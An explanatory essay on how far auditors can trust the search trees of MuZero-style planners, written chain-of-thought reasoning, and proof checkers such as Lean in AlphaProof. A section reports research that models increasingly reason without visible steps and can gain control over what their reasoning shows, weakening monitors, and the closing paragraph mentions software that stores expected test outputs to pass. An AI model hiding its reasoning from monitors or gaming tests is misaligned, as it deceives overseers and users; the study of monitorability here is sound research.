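MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, makes it possible to study the loss of exact rules separately. When it plays Go, the board is visible, the winner is clear and games are cheap to repeat, but the search doesn't use the rules to work out what follows a move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions that take the place of the rules and AlphaZero's network:

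1. A representation function turns the current board into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers.
2. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible move, and produces the next hidden state and any points scored.
3. A prediction function gives a policy and a value for each hidden state.

Monte Carlo tree search then works much as it does in AlphaZero, except that every position below the root is a hidden state. To train the functions, the program takes a position from a finished game, applies the next five moves that were really played, and adjusts the network to reduce

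l = Σ (lʳ + lᵛ + lᵖ) + c‖θ‖²

The sum covers the starting position and the five steps after it. At each step, the three terms measure the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy. No term compares the hidden state with the real board. Two Go positions that differ only by a worthless stone could share a hidden state, because the same moves are good in both.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, even though it searched with a learned model while AlphaZero had the exact rules. MuZero still kept up when Schrittwieser and colleagues gave both programs up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as the searches in training.

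An auditor can still read part of MuZero's tree, because its branches stand for real moves. In Go, the auditor can play the principal variation on a board, give the final position to the representation function, and compare the resulting value with the one in the tree. A large difference means the learned model went wrong somewhere in that sequence. But this check relies on a separate program that implements the rules of Go. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) includes MuZero's design among the world models for machines that act in the physical world, where no program can supply the true next situation.

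### Turning hidden states back into boards

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to make MuZero's hidden states readable. They trained small versions of it on 9-by-9 Go, on Gomoku (a game won by getting five stones in a row) and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Each version included a decoder, an extra network that learned to redraw the board or screen from the hidden state.

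Adding the decoder didn't consistently make the programs weaker. The Go version was about 89 Elo points stronger than one without a decoder, while the average score in Breakout fell from 383 to 359. So a learned model can be made somewhat more readable without much loss in performance, at least in small programs.

In the two board games, the decoded pictures were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after 20 moves. They were also worse for positions typical of early training, which the final program no longer reached. In Breakout, the decoder couldn't redraw the ball even on the current screen. The hidden state may still have contained the ball's position, since a decoder, like a concept probe, can miss information that is there.

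One decoded Gomoku tree contained illegal moves. In one branch, a player put a stone on an occupied point, and in another, White completed five in a row after Black had won. MuZero gets a list of legal moves for the current position, so it doesn't play illegal ones, but nothing removes them deeper in the tree. The value in the second branch still favoured Black, and Guei and colleagues found that values stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game.

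MuZero can therefore choose good moves even when part of its search tree makes no sense. Averaging helps because, in Go, the values along a line were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the errors partly cancelled. But a line that breaks the rules gives an auditor a poor explanation of the move.

Deeper search is also a less reliable check than it is in chess. Guei and colleagues found that more search passes made the Go and Gomoku versions stronger but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of passes, possibly because errors in the learned model built up.

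### Moves that the system would rarely choose

MuZero learns its model from its own games, so it sees few examples of what happens after moves it avoids. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect in three simpler tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and Breakout. For the pole, it compared the reward the model predicted with the real one for all 256 possible sequences of eight pushes. The less likely MuZero was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Even for MuZero's usual behaviour, the errors grew with the number of steps the model predicted ahead.

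To test the model by itself, He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search gave every action equal priority, and replaced the value estimates with random play inside the model. The search still worked to some degree in the pole-balancing task, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two tasks. This weakness normally doesn't show because the policy keeps the search close to familiar actions.

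This matters when an auditor asks why the system didn't do something else, which is one of the most useful questions an auditor can ask. In the chess example with the trapped rook, the auditor played the rejected king move and found the reply that refuted it. Asking MuZero about a rejected action sends the search to where its model is least accurate. The resulting line may describe consequences that would never occur, yet it looks no different from a reliable one. Jinke He and colleagues didn't test board games, where MuZero's results with long searches suggest that its model is more accurate.

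### How much the search decides

A search tree explains a decision only if the search affected it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of MuZero that used search for different purposes on eight tasks, including 9-by-9 Go, Sokoban, Ms. Pacman and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

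| What the program uses tree search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looks one step ahead when learning) | 46.7% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Setting the targets that the policy learns from | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the gain came from search during training. Once training was over, the policy alone did nearly as well as the full program in most tasks. Search after training helped strongly only in Go and Acrobot, a task in which the program swings up a jointed arm. In the other tasks, the search tree behind an action will often have made no difference, because the policy would have picked the same action by itself. An auditor can check this by comparing the policy's first choice with the final one. If they match, the explanation has to come mainly from inside the network.

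Hamrick and colleagues tested an argument often made by supporters of planning, that it helps in unfamiliar situations. They trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified Ms. Pacman, then tested them on new ones. Searching with a learned model of the game helped very slightly up to 125 passes, but scores dropped sharply with more. Searching with the game's exact rules instead helped more, but scores levelled off far below those of a program trained on the new mazes.

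The researchers also tested a different kind of search, in which the program tried every action in turn and took the one with the best value. Its scores collapsed, even with a perfect simulator. The value estimates were apparently poor for actions that the policy would rarely choose. Not every network has this problem, since Leela solved more puzzles when a one-move search compared its value outputs. But the result means that an accurate world model doesn't make a planner dependable if its evaluation is wrong in unfamiliar situations.

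### Written reasoning

Large language models usually answer without tree search, but many first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This text can resemble a principal variation, and it is easier to read than MuZero's hidden states.

In a minimax search, a score affects the move through a known rule, so an auditor can change the score and work out which move should follow. Written reasoning steps, however, affect an answer only through the network that reads them, and the network can also calculate things it doesn't write down. For example, Leela's network looks several moves ahead without producing any text.

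An auditor can test a written step by editing it. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68, and that the total is 408. The auditor changes 68 to 78 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 418, its answer depended on the written step. If it still answers 408, either the model had already computed the answer or it corrected the error, and the auditor can't tell which from the text alone.

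| Record | Can a person read the steps? | Can a program check them? | Do they lead to the choice by a known rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's tree | Yes | Yes, with the rules of the game | Yes |
| MuZero's tree | The moves, but not the positions | Only if a separate program knows the rules | Yes |
| A chain of thought | Yes | Sometimes, as with arithmetic | No |

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. It describes leading models as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

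The difficulty of the task also affects how much a chain of thought reveals. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* describes an experiment that gave eleven models questions with hints about the answer. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint needed real calculation, they wrote the calculation out. This suggests that a chain of thought is most informative when the network can't do the work without it.

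Networks can do a growing amount of work without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, and that some changes in network design have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. OpenAI calls measures of these abilities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but expects written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

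The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports similar trends from pre-release tests, including models solving more hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor have weakened faster than the institute expected. A position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), had already warned that the opportunity to monitor models by reading their reasoning might be fragile, and asked developers to consider this when making design decisions.

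A search program has to build a tree to choose a move, but the tree explains less of the choice as that choice depends more on the network.

### Systems with a proof checker

Some systems let people check an answer without understanding how the program found it. AlphaProof, which DeepMind presented in 2024, combines a learned network, a search, and Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The network suggests steps, and Lean accepts or rejects each one.

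Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The network suggests writing the numbers as 2a and 2b. Lean accepts this and returns what is left to prove, that 2a + 2b is twice some whole number. Lean rejects ab as that whole number, but if the network suggests a + b, Lean confirms that 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which completes the proof.

Even if an auditor can't predict the network's suggestions, such as a + b, or trace their causes inside the network, they can still be sure that the theorem holds because Lean checks the proof. The network's mistakes can waste time or leave the problem unsolved, but they can't lead to a false proof being accepted unless Lean has a bug. KataGo had no comparable check to protect it against the cyclic attack.

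The remaining risk is that people state the wrong theorem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. Such translations can contain small errors. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Someone who forgets this may write a different theorem from the one they meant, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it.

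### Which tasks allow a checker

A checker needs an exact requirement to test answers against, and it is practical only if checking an answer takes much less work than finding it. One multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 = 8,051, while finding those factors from 8,051 takes many attempts. The answer must also contain everything the check depends on. A proof meets this condition, but a plan for treating a patient doesn't, because its success depends on how the patient responds.

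Many developers now train language models with rewards from automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and programming. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which studies this kind of training, notes that many real-world reasoning tasks can't be verified. Often a program can check only part of a task.

| Task | What a program can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Whether every step is valid | Whether the theorem says what people meant |
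| Forced mate in chess | Whether every defence loses | Nothing that matters to the result |
| Ordinary chess move | Whether the move is legal | Usually, whether it is the best move |
| Delivery route | Whether it reaches every address within 100 km | For a large route, whether a shorter one exists, except at great cost |
| Software with tests | Whether the tested inputs give the right output | What happens with other inputs |
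| A car's planned path | Whether it avoids the predicted paths of other vehicles | Whether those predictions are right |

Whether a checker is practical can depend on the requirement it checks. Confirming that the delivery route is short enough takes a few additions, but confirming that it is the shortest may take an enormous search. Engineers can therefore get firmer assurance by asking for an answer that meets a fixed standard than by asking for the best one.

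Partial checks can also be misleading. A program that stores the expected outputs of its software tests will pass them all but fail on other inputs. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret, or by replacing the tests with a proof that the program is correct for all inputs.
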